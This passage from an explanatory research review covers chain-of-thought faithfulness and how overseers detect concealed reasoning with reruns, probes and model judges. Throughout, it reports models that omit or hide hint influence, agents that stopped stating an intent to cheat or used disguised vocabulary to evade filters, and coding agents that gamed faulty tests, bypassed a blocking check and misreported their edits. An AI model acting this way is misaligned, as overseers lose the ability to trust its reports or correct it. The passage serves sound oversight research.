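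A model can score about 0.9 at k = 16 even if it rarely mentions the hint. Two models could each mention the hint in 13 per cent of their samples, one at that rate on every question and the other always on 13 per cent of the questions and never on the rest. Both would score 0.13 at k = 1, but at k = 16 the first would score about 0.9 and the second would still score 0.13. A score that rises with k therefore shows that the omission varies from run to run on the same question, but an overseer reading one trace per question would learn about the hint equally rarely from either model.

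Errors by the judge could also raise the score. Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 traces by hand, and their figures imply that 16 of these mentioned the hint as an influence. The judge found only five of the 16 and wrongly counted nine others. These errors nearly cancel out in a simple percentage, but faithful@k needs only one mention among k traces, so wrongly counted traces inflate it more as k grows. If the judge wrongly counts 11 per cent of traces without such a mention, a model that never makes one would score about 0.84 at k = 16. The flat scores for black squares show that the judge didn't wrongly count traces at the same rate for every hint. It may have done so mostly with the professor hint, where a trace can bring up the professor without saying that the advice mattered.

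### Whether the trace carried the influence

A trace that doesn't mention a hint might still be how the hint changed the answer. The hint could have led the model to write a different argument, which then led it to a different conclusion. Or the model could have taken the answer straight from the hint and written an argument that made no difference. Zaman and Srivastava separated these possibilities with causal mediation analysis, using only traces that didn't mention the hint. They combined prompts and traces from different runs and measured the probability of the suggested answer. With invented probabilities, the comparison looks like this:

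| Prompt | Trace | Probability of the suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.35 |

The direct effect of the hint, with the trace held fixed, is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The indirect effect, from changing the trace without showing the model the hint, is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. In this example, a substantial part of the hint's influence passes through the trace, even though the trace never mentions the hint.

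With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares. With metadata, Qwen-3-32B's traces made the suggested answer less likely, so the hint must have worked despite them.

One question was whether a coin could travel across a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model answered no, writing that the coin would meet too much resistance and probably sink. With a hint that the professor favored yes, it answered yes, writing that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along, and didn't mention the professor. The new argument may have led the model to answer yes, but a reader would not learn why the model's argument had changed.

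An indirect effect is good evidence that the reasoning trace influenced the model's action. It is little help in detecting concealment, because a model that deliberately wrote a misleading argument and then relied on it would show the same effect.

### Omitted by chance or by disposition

Further samples may not reliably show whether a model left content out through compression or because it is truly unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava expect the content to appear only in the first case. But a model that tries to conceal something may sometimes fail, so the content would appear in one sample of 16 just as it would if the model had omitted it by chance. A model may also omit something every time without hiding it.

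Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found what looks like a consistent omission of this kind. They asked Qwen3-8B to diagnose patients with thyroid conditions from their records, choosing from a list of ten diagnoses. For each record and each attribute they tested, they took up to 2,000 samples with the attribute in the prompt and as many without it. They then estimated the smallest share of correct answers that the attribute must have influenced, using the same calculation that g-mean² uses for hints. If the model is right 50 per cent of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40 per cent when it doesn't, that share is 10 in 50, or 20 per cent. A model that reported its reasons should use the patient's sex in the reasoning for at least 20 per cent of its correct answers. Merely repeating the patient's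 sex doesn't count, because models often copy out the whole record before they start reasoning.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and an entry in the medication history called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent, but the traces almost never used either. These averages cover only cases where the attribute raised accuracy by more than eight points, so they don't apply to every patient. Qwen3-8B also left out the influence of age and sex in a different set of medical cases.

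A model might avoid mentioning a patient's sex because it learned in training that the subject is sensitive. That explanation is less convincing for the medication entry, which readers probably wouldn't object to. Bürger and colleagues leave the cause open. The omission is consistent enough that another 16 samples would probably not reveal the influence, and there is no sign that the model was hiding it.

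Sixteen samples would in any case give only a rough estimate of how often the missing content appears. If it appears in one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to 30 per cent. If it appears in none, the rate could still be as high as 17 per cent. More samples would narrow these ranges but take more computation. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of processor time on models with no more than 31 billion parameters, which is far too much for a developer to use on each flag.

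Samples also show how the model generally behaves on a prompt, not what happened in the run that the overseer flagged. Bürger and colleagues note that even if an attribute influenced a fifth of the correct answers, their experiment can't show which ones.

Suppose the developer reruns the coding agent 16 times, and it edits the test file every time. In one run it writes that the documentation contradicts the test, in another that changing the test is the quickest way to pass, and in the other 14 it gives no reason. A developer who already had a view of the agent could stop at whichever run supported it. To avoid this, the developer should set the number of runs in advance and count every reason that appears. In this example, the developer would conclude that the agent rarely explains such edits and can give either reason.

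### Asking the model to fill the gap

Showing the model its trace and asking what happened between two steps takes less effort than rerunning it. The model may then expand a terse trace into a full argument that the overseer can follow. But it has no record of computation it never wrote down, so it has to reconstruct the step, and it will tend to produce whatever explanation best fits the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when it described carrying the 1 in a sum it had worked out another way. A model that is concealing something may answer as fluently as an honest one, and it also has a reason to make its answer reassuring.

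If an honest agent answers with an invented reason that turns out to be false, an overseer may mistake it for a lie about the original edit.

No experiment seems to have directly tested how often such expansions match what a model did. For now, a developer can treat an expansion as a lead to check. If the coding agent explains that the documentation gives 0 as the right result for an empty list, the developer can look for that passage and check the log to see whether the agent opened the documentation before it edited the test. If the agent opened it only afterwards, the explanation is wrong even though the documentation supports the edit.

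Asking several copies of the model separately for an explanation may also help. METR points out that two copies would have to coordinate to tell the same lie. If their explanations conflict, at least one is invented. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because copies that read the same trace are likely to guess the same reason.

### Doing the step without writing

If the missing content is a step of reasoning, the developer can have the model do that step and answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. If the model succeeds, it's plausible that it also did the step without writing it down in the original run. Failure would suggest that the step happened somewhere else and that the overseer should look for it. The no-writing time horizon indicates what a model can generally do without writing, but this test checks whether it can do the particular step.

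METR used this kind of test in its experiment on clues. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002.

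METR also gave the models each clue without the mathematics problem and told them to write only the number it pointed to. If a model was right at least 99 per cent of the time, METR called the clue trivial for that model. If it was right no more than 1 per cent of the time, the clue required written reasoning.

The models often used trivial clues without mentioning them. With clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and it was unsure about those. This supports both halves of the test, that models leave out steps they can do silently and that they almost always write down the steps they can't.

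METR's standard was lenient, however. A trace passed if it either showed every major step or acknowledged the clue. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2. It then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. This trace passes because it contains the calculation, even though it gives a false source for it. The three runs in 21,272 therefore don't show how often models misrepresent their sources. METR had also told the models forcefully to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time. This instruction may have made the models mention the clues more often.

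Even an incomplete trace often revealed that the model had used a clue. METR had OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the trace, but not the clue, and judge whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on trivial clues. The design may explain some of this success, because the runs with clues and the runs without them came from different prompts and problems of different difficulty. o3's false positive rate was also twice that of the overseer in the invented example.

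The results of Bürger and colleagues seem to conflict with METR's. When Qwen3-8B had to answer without reasoning, it gave the correct diagnosis less than 1 per cent of the time in the cases they counted. It therefore needed the trace, yet the trace left out the patient's sex. The model may have used the trace for other work, such as converting laboratory values, and silently taken the patient's sex into account at the end. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took traces generated from prompts without the attribute and added the attribute to the prompt at the point where the model had settled on an answer, leaving the trace unchanged. This produced only 7 per cent of the usual effect for sex and 14 per cent for the medication entry. Most of the influence must have worked through the written reasoning, by biasing what the model wrote about other things.

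The two experiments tested different kinds of content. METR's difficult clues required several consecutive steps devoted to the clue, whereas a patient's sex can influence many small choices without being the subject of any step. Bürger and colleagues suggest that traces will become reliable when a model has to spend enough consecutive steps on what the overseer is looking for, but they haven't tested this.

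The no-writing test is therefore best suited to missing calculations and deductions. For the coding agent, the developer could show it everything it had seen before the edit and ask it to say immediately whether the function or the test is wrong. If the agent chooses correctly in 95 of 100 attempts, it could have worked this out silently before the edit. If it does no better than chance, it may have guessed, worked the answer out in shorthand, or had another reason for the edit. The developer should try several wordings before concluding that the agent can't do the step, because a poor prompt can also make it fail.

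Neither result reveals the motive, since an agent can also spot an easy pass without writing.

### Changing what the reader would do

Concealment depends on what a reader would do with the missing content, so the most direct test is to change that and nothing else. Suppose the developer runs the coding agent 100 times with each of two instructions:

- An automatic filter will stop any run whose reasoning mentions a change to a test file.
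- An automatic filter will record any mention of a change to a test file, and the run will continue.

Both instructions draw the agent's attention to test files and tell it that something is reading its trace. If it edits the test in 80 runs under each instruction but mentions the edit in 16 of them under the first and 64 under the second, it is responding to the consequences of mentioning the edit, since length pressure should remove the remark equally often under both. The developer should also compare the length of the whole trace, because a general drop in length would be weaker evidence than the loss of that one remark.

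Nobody seems to have measured how well this test separates innocent models from concealing ones. *Unspoken Hints* used a fairly similar method. It examined reasoning by GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash on four sets of mathematics and logic problems while varying the hints, including whether they were correct. But it didn't vary what a reader would do on learning about the hint.

Comparisons between kinds of hint can't isolate the effect of a reader's likely reaction, because the hints also differed in format and in how easy they were to use. METR notes that in Anthropic's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a suggestion from a professor 60 per cent of the time, but never acknowledged a clue from the code that graded its answer. The difference looks like concealment because a reader would object more to the second hint. Zaman and Srivastava's flat scores for metadata could also reflect concealment.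 But METR found that small changes in how a clue appeared could alter how often the model acknowledged it.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests the test could work. When OpenAI penalised an agent for revealing its intent to cheat, the agent stopped stating that intent in its trace but continued some of the cheating. The copies of Mythos 5 that adopted a "disguised vocabulary" did so because they believed a filter would stop them. GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote much less when it knew OpenAI was monitoring its trace, but the difference there was whether anyone was reading, rather than what the reader would do.

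A change in what the model mentions would still need careful interpretation. The threat of a filter might lead the agent to hide an edit that it had previously left out only for brevity. The test would then show that the agent is willing to conceal something, but not that it did so in the flagged run. The threat might also deter some edits, and the runs that still contain one would then no longer be comparable. A consistent difference is evidence of concealment only if it concerns the missing content itself, since Haiku's errors at poker were almost all in one direction even though it wasn't hiding anything.

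If nothing changes, concealment becomes less likely but remains possible. The agent may not believe the instruction, or may recognise it as a test. An agent that had learned from past penalties never to mention test edits would also stay silent under both instructions.

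## How faithfulness scores, model judges and probes treat honest traces

Rerunning a model many times takes too much computation to do for every trace in a training run, so a developer needs a cheaper detector to decide which traces deserve it. Researchers have built three kinds:

- Perturbation scores delete or corrupt steps in a trace and measure how much the answer changes.
- Model judges read the trace and rate it. An overseer that works from the text is a detector of this kind.
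- Probes look in the network's activations for patterns that tend to accompany unfaithful traces.

The usual measure for comparing these detectors is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful trace a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has 0.5. A detector below 0.5 tends to give faithful traces the more suspicious scores.

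AUROC gives only a rough idea of a detector's false positive rate. If the scores for faithful and unfaithful traces follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.78 that caught half of the unfaithful traces would also flag about 14 per cent of the faithful ones. The overseer in the invented example flagged 1.89 per cent, and that was enough to make the real cases hard to find among the false alarms.

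### What the human labels record

Researchers need traces with known labels to test a detector. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 traces from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions about logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each trace faithful or unfaithful. They discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle, which partly explains their high final agreement.

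The experts couldn't see the models' computation, so they relied on signs in the text. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, at 24 per cent. Another was a conclusion that the model reversed without explanation. A trace that omits a step or silently corrects an error could therefore count as unfaithful, even if the cause was innocent. The labels don't record intent, so a test that uses them can't measure how well a detector finds concealment.

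Some of the labels are also hard to understand. One question was what "coma" originally stood for. The model traced the word to the Greek for "deep sleep" and correctly concluded that it hadn't stood for anything. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, although its steps seem consistent.

### Deleting steps from a trace

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested several detectors on these labels. They had 1,303 labelled traces, divided as follows:

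| Answer | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 |

A rule that flagged every trace with a wrong answer would catch 69 per cent of the unfaithful traces and wrongly flag 29 per cent of the faithful ones, for an AUROC of about 0.70. An overseer could use this rule only if it knew the right answers. The 69 per cent figure also depends on the version of the labels, and would be 52 per cent using the counts Shen and colleagues published.

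The main perturbation score in the benchmark deletes one step at a time:

score = (1/T) × Σ |P(a | whole trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|

T is the number of steps, a is the model's answer, and the sum runs over all steps. P is the probability that the model gives answer a after reading the question and the trace. A high score means the answer depends on many of the written steps, which is supposed to be a sign of faithfulness.

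On the 633 traces from Llama and Qwen that had these scores, AUROC was 0.349 (uncertainty range 0.305 to 0.389). Given one faithful and one unfaithful trace, the score identified the unfaithful one about 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

This is probably because a model that really solved a problem can solve it again when a step is missing. Two invented traces of two steps each illustrate this. In the first, the model works out that 12 boxes of 8 jars hold 96 jars and that 76 remain after someone takes 20. In the second, the model can't solve an algebra problem, but the user suggests option B, so the model writes two steps that lead to B. The experimenters calculate the score from the question and the trace, without the user's suggestion.

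| Trace | P with whole trace | P without step 1 | P without step 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved honestly | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Written to fit the suggestion | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.425 |

The model can work out 76 from the question alone, so deleting a step has little effect on the answer and the honest trace looks unfaithful. In the second case, the model can reach B only through the written steps, so deleting either one has a large effect and the trace looks faithful.

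The scores fit this explanation. Faithful traces with right answers had the lowest average score, 0.230, and unfaithful traces with right answers had the highest, 0.405. AUROC was 0.333 among right answers and 0.470 among wrong answers, the latter indistinguishable from chance. Presumably a model that has made an honest mistake can't easily reproduce its wrong answer from the question alone, so it depends on its trace about as much as a model that is rationalizing.

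Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in traces where a hint had changed the answer and the model didn't mention it. AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. All the honest traces in that test came from problems the models had already solved without help, which weakens the support this result provides.

The score measures how far the answer depends on the written steps. By that standard the trace that argues for option B is faithful, since the model needed it to reach B. The human labellers asked instead whether the trace gave the real basis for the answer. A developer can still use the score to measure dependence, but one who treats a low score as grounds for suspicion will mostly suspect models that are competent enough to answer without the written steps. The score also can't distinguish a coding agent that edits a test because the documentation showed the test was wrong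 from one that only wants a pass, since both will make the edit whichever sentence the developer deletes from the trace.

Reversing the score would raise its AUROC from 0.349 to 0.651, but an overseer would then be suspicious whenever a model needed its written reasoning, even on hard problems, where a model should need it.

### Other automatic scores

Angdembay and colleagues also tried a check in which a small language model counts the steps that don't follow from the question and the earlier steps. Among right answers, this count had an AUROC of 0.62, the same as a count of all the steps. The share of unsupported steps did no better than chance, so the check mostly penalized long traces. Among wrong answers, no automatic score clearly beat chance.

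Faulty labels could explain these results, so a test without human labellers is useful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built one from pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they gave one copy of a model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both should deny that she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

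Given a faithful and an unfaithful explanation, a good metric should score the faithful one higher. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, and none beat chance reliably in all eight tests. The metric that rewords the trace and checks whether the answer stays the same came closest, beating chance reliably in five. The metric that replaces the trace with dots scored the faithful explanation higher in 82 per cent of pairs on the fact-checking task with Qwen, but in only 28 per cent with Gemma.

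A few metrics scored close to zero. They output only yes or no, so they presumably gave both explanations in most pairs the same verdict, and a tie counted as a failure. The low scores therefore don't mean that these metrics rate unfaithful explanations higher. The test also depends on the model accepting the false information, which it often didn't seem to do in one of the tasks.

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) ran a further comparison in *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*, using constructed cases where they knew the truth. Angdembay and colleagues report that metrics related to the step-removal score fell below chance there too. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be just a quirk of two people's labels.

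### Judges and honest mistakes

Angdembay and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge all 1,303 traces. They gave it the question, the options and the trace, but not the right answer, and it rated each trace from 0 to 100 for unfaithfulness. The table compares the judge's AUROC with that of the step-removal score.

| Detector | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
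| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

Among the detectors that worked from text or answers, only the judge did better than flagging every wrong answer, but it was much less accurate on traces with wrong answers. Assuming the same bell curves as before, a judge that caught half of the unfaithful traces would wrongly flag about 9 per cent of the faithful traces with right answers and 26 per cent of those with wrong answers.

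Honest mistakes are the hardest case because a mistake looks the same whatever its cause. Suppose a model writes that 12 boxes of 8 make 98, that someone removes 20, and that 78 remain. It may have multiplied wrong and followed the error through, or it may have settled on 78 because a user suggested it and written 98 to get there. A judge can notice a gap in a trace written to reach a chosen answer more easily when that answer is right, because an honest trace would usually contain a derivation that works. When the answer is wrong, both kinds of trace contain an error, and the judge has to guess whether the model relied on it.

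The judge also tended to treat wrong answers as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Although it was told that faithful reasoning can lead to a wrong answer, its ratings predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684. A model training on hard tasks makes many honest mistakes, and these would cause many of the false alarms from an overseer with this tendency.

The judge's AUROC varied widely by subject. On algebra, it was 0.88 even for wrong answers, perhaps because a reader can check each line. For wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions, it was 0.60.

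Shen and colleagues reported that judges did worse on traces from more advanced models, and suggested that these models write more plausible false explanations. Part of the drop comes from their measure, F1, which combines precision with the share of unfaithful traces the judge catches. F1 tends to fall when unfaithful traces are rarer, even if the judge recognises them equally well. On algebra, the better judge's F1 fell from 73 for Qwen's traces to 42 for Gemini's, but the F1 of random guessing also fell, from 41 to 14. AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfaithful traces are. Among wrong answers, the judge that Angdembay and colleagues used had an AUROC ranging from 0.60 on Llama's traces to 0.66 on GPT-4o-mini's.

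### Too suspicious of sound steps, too easy on missing ones

Mittal and Arike (*C2-Faith*, 2026) measured false alarms directly. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, and made a faulty copy of each by replacing one step with an illogical version. Three models then did two separate tasks, judging single steps in context and looking for a faulty step in a whole solution. The table gives percentages.

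| Judge | Faulty steps caught | Sound steps flagged | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 40.4 |

When the judges searched whole solutions for errors, they wrongly flagged about half of the sound ones. Asking a judge to locate an error may encourage it to find one. Judging each step separately might be no better. At o4-mini's false-alarm rate of 10.4 per cent per step, a sound solution of typical length, 13 steps, would have a 76 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

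The judges named the right step in only 56 to 68 per cent of the faulty solutions, and their wrong picks tended to come too early. A reviewer who checks only the step a judge names may therefore find no error there and dismiss a correct flag.

These models are from 2025, and Mittal and Arike used one prompt for each task. In the comparison by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, the newer Gemini-3-Flash wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of error-free solutions. Better models and more careful prompts can evidently prevent many of these false alarms, at least in mathematics.

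Missing steps had the opposite effect. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10 and 70 per cent of the steps from the middle of each solution and had the judges rate its coverage from 0 to 4, on a scale devised by Emmons and colleagues. With 70 per cent of those steps gone, the judges still gave average ratings of about 3, whereas GPT-4.1 gave 2.17 when it could see the missing steps. The gap is large, though the lower rating comes from a model rather than a person. The judges seem to have assumed that solutions that read smoothly were complete.

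An overseer like these would raise few false alarms about unwritten steps unless it was told to look for them. It would also miss an important omission if the remaining text was coherent. If the coding agent had left out its reason for editing the test, a coherent account of the edit might have satisfied the overseer, whether the reason was good or bad.

Even judges with apparently the same task can give very different results. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 traces in which a hint had influenced the answer. The share of traces classified as faithful differed by up to 12.9 percentage points overall, and by up to 43.4 points for one type of hint. The classifiers also ranked the models differently by faithfulness.

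*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the classifiers agreed least when the hint was about what the user believes, with a kappa of 0.06. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A developer who switches overseers may therefore see the flag rate change sharply even though the model has not changed.

### Reading the activations

Probes don't depend on how a trace reads, so they might distinguish honest mistakes from rationalizations that look the same. Angdembay and colleagues trained simple probes on the activations of Llama and Qwen at the end of each trace. Among wrong answers, where the automatic scores had failed, the probe for Llama scored 0.71, or 0.67 when the researchers chose the layer without using the test cases. The probe for Qwen scored 0.62, which could be due to chance.

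Among traces with right answers, the probe for Qwen reached 0.70. The probe for Llama reached 0.76, but Llama produced only 26 unfaithful traces with right answers, too few to rule out chance. Success with one model therefore didn't predict success with the other. Angdembay and colleagues trained new probes for each model and didn't test any probe on a different model.

Probes trained on wrong answers performed close to chance on right answers, and vice versa, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57. The difference inside the network between honest and unfaithful reasoning may depend on whether the answer is right, but the samples were too small to settle this.

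Adding a probe to a judge can still improve results. For Llama's wrong answers, their scores were almost unrelated, and averaging them raised AUROC from 0.60 for the judge alone to 0.70. This result comes from only 144 traces.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, had better results with hints. They studied answers that matched a hint the trace never mentioned. They asked the same question without the hint to separate cases where the model would have chosen that answer anyway, so leaving out the hint was harmless, from cases where the hint had changed its answer. They then trained probes to distinguish the two in Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

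Probes that read the model's activations at the end of the trace beat GPT-5-nano, a judge that read the text. Probes did about as well as the judge when they read the activations before the model began writing. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger judge might have matched the later probes. As in other hint tests, some of the changes of answer may have had nothing to do with the hint.

Mirtaheri and Belkin found that a probe of Qwen's activations could identify which option the hint had suggested with 99 per cent accuracy at the start of the trace and 95 per cent at the end, though it was near chance in the middle. They could also recover the suggested option when the model had rejected it. An honest model that reads a hint and ignores it still carries information about the hint, so finding that information doesn't show that the hint influenced the answer.

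### Unfaithful traces made to order

Human labels are slow to produce, and the benchmark has only 340 unfaithful traces. Developers can make more themselves, but a detector trained on them may learn to recognise how they were made. Angdembay and colleagues compared two methods.

The researchers first gave a model the correct answer to a mathematics problem and told it to write convincing reasoning for it. In all seven models tested, probes could distinguish these traces from ones in which the same model had solved problems itself. But when the researchers tested these probes on the human-labelled traces, AUROC was 0.43 on Llama's wrong answers and 0.56 on its right ones, neither better than chance. Qwen's probes also failed on right answers.

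The second method used hints. When a model got a problem wrong, the researchers asked it again, this time suggesting the correct answer but saying they weren't sure of it. They kept the trace if the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion. Probes trained on these traces had an average AUROC of 0.62 on Llama's human-labelled wrong answers, which is modest but unlikely to be chance. Probes trained only on the questions didn't transfer to those answers, so the difficulty of the problems probably doesn't explain the result.

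The same method failed for Qwen with hints on mathematics problems. With hints on logic problems, it worked slightly for Qwen, at 0.55, and failed for Llama. The hinted traces all ended in right answers, but what the probes learned from them carried over only to traces that ended in wrong answers, and nobody knows why. Many of the switches may also have happened by chance, since Llama solved 59 per cent of those problems when it tried again without the hint.

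Instructing the model to justify an answer was the cleaner method, but it produced less realistic traces. A model told to do this is openly following an instruction, and its activations may mostly reflect instruction-following. The same doubt applies to concealment detectors that a developer has tested only on models told to hide something.

The two filter instructions in the coding agent example could provide more natural cases, because neither tells the agent what to leave out. The agent did not mention its edit in 64 runs with the threat of a stop and in 16 without it, so the threat would account for about 48 of the 64 omissions. The other 16 would have happened anyway, and the developer couldn't tell which they were, so a quarter of the traces labelled as concealment would be mislabelled.

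## Deciding a flagged case without excusing too much

When an overseer flags the coding agent that promised to fix a function and edited a test file instead, the developer has to respond, usually without knowing why the agent did it. A reasonable order is:

1. Check that the overseer read the action correctly.
2. Name an innocent cause that would fit.
3. Work out what else should be true if that was the cause.
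4. Run the cheapest test that could refute it.
5. Weigh the harm of the action, whatever its cause.

This resembles what the essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* calls model forensics. Investigators list possible reasons for a model's behaviour, derive a prediction from each, and test it by changing the prompt or environment. The essay collects ten alarming cases in which closer study found a harmless explanation. In one, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only a certain tool and broke that instruction when the tool stopped working. It no longer did so once the instructions covered tool failure.

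### What the agent did

The developer should start with the edit. If it only changed the spacing, there is little to investigate. If it changed the test's expected result, the developer should check whether the agent disclosed the change anywhere, including in its final report.

Ozer and Nti (2026) found in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* that both checks are easy to get wrong. They gave seven models 20 small coding tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task counted as done when all the tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 attempts. They edited the test file in only 27 of those 467 and changed their own code to satisfy the faulty test in the other 440, so an overseer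 that watched only the test file would have missed 94 per cent of the cheating.

A keyword search of the agents' reports found 95 that disclosed the conflict. Two model judges agreed that 259 disclosed it at least partly, often in vague phrases such as "compatibility value". An overseer that relied on keywords would have wrongly accused many agents of disclosing nothing.

### A cause and its predictions

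The edit and the failure to mention it need separate explanations. Ambiguous instructions might explain why an agent edited a test, but not why it left the edit out of its trace. Kimi K3, one of the models that Ozer and Nti tested, cheated 83 times and disclosed the cheating at least partly every time.

Suppose again that the project's documentation contradicts the test. The best innocent explanation may be an unwritten step. If so, the developer should find that:

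- The agent opened the documentation before it made the edit.
- It can say immediately, without written reasoning, that the test is wrong.
- In a copy of the project where the documentation agrees with the test, it leaves the test alone and fixes the function.
- It mentions the edit about as often when a mention would stop the run as when it wouldn't.

An agent that was only trying to pass easily could match the first two predictions. Changing the documentation better tests why it made the edit, and changing the consequences of mentioning the edit better tests why it didn't mention it.

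The developer should still begin with the log, because reading it takes little effort. If the agent had no access to the documentation's contents before the edit, the developer can rule out this explanation and consider another. Reruns can also be practical. The 600 attempts in the main part of Ozer and Nti's experiment cost about $14, although reruns on real projects would cost far more than on their tiny tasks.

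### When a test clears too much

Ozer and Nti also tested whether ambiguity explained the cheating. They told the agents that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and instructed them to leave such a test failing and report the conflict. No model cheated in 280 attempts. This instruction is a good test of ambiguity because unclear priorities can't explain any cheating that continues after it.

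Cases where the cheating stops are harder to judge. Gemini 3.6 Flash had cheated in all 120 of its earlier attempts. It recognised the conflict in its reasoning every time but never explained it clearly, and in 64 reports it said or implied that its code followed the specification. Gemini also stopped cheating under the new instruction, but that instruction told the agents that reporting a conflict was acceptable. It therefore changed both which rule came first and how a reader would react to such a report. Concluding that Gemini had merely been confused would excuse its misleading reports as well as its code.

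A failed prediction can also mislead. The essay on warning shots describes Kimi K2 Thinking working on a code library whose existing errors blocked it from saving its changes. In 13 per cent of attempts, it bypassed the block instead of fixing the errors. The investigators suspected that it was avoiding work, and it did take fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix. They also expected that a model which knew it was doing wrong would choose a narrow review that would miss the shortcut. Kimi never chose the narrow review, but they drew only a weak conclusion because it might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice. Before relying on a test like this, a developer should check that it catches a model known to hide its shortcuts.

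A model may also have several reasons at once, so an innocent cause can be real and still explain only part of what the model did. In *why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson studied a task in which Kimi K2.5, while improving an email to investors, discovered that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model disclosed such concerns in the email 65 per cent of the time. When Aditya and Gerson removed the ethical content, the rate fell to 35 per cent, and it came close to zero only when they removed several possible reasons together. The reasons the model cited most often did not have the largest effect.

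### Harm

The developer can undo the damage before knowing the cause. Whether or not the agent was honest, a person should check the edited test before anyone relies on it, and sooner if it covers something like payments. An agent that is right about a faulty test may still have broken an instruction not to touch it. Qwen3.7-Plus did this 18 times in Ozer and Nti's experiment, and in one report it described the edit as having "fixed a bug".

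The cause matters more for what the developer does next. According to the essay on warning shots, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough for a confused model, but a model that intends to escape oversight will find a way round it. If the developer can't establish the cause and a repeat would do serious harm, a stronger safeguard than the filter is the better choice. If a repeat would do little harm, the developer can record the case and wait for more like it.

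### How far one result should move the odds

The overseer in the invented example flagged 90 concealing traces and 1,888 honest ones, so a flagged trace has a 4.6 per cent chance of concealing something. Suppose the developer runs a further test on each flagged trace. The table gives the percentage of each kind of trace that produces each result, again with invented figures.

| Result | Concealing | Honest | Likelihood ratio |
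|---|---|---|---|
| Points to concealment | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Unclear | 16 | 14 | 1.1 |
| Points to innocence | 24 | 80 | 0.3 |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. It shows how much more often a result occurs with concealment than without it, and it changes the odds in a simple way:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of concealment start at 90 to 1,888, or 0.048. From there:

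- If the test points to concealment, the odds rise to 0.48, a probability of 32 per cent.
- If a second, independent test then gives a result five times likelier under concealment, the odds rise to 2.4, or 70 per cent.
- If the first test points to innocence instead, the odds fall to 0.014, or 1.4 per cent.

After a result that is ten times more likely under concealment than under honesty, the trace is still twice as likely to be honest as not. That justifies having a person read the case carefully, but not penalising the model, because two of every three penalties would fall on honest traces. Even if the probability of concealment were 70 per cent, three in ten penalties would fall on honest traces.

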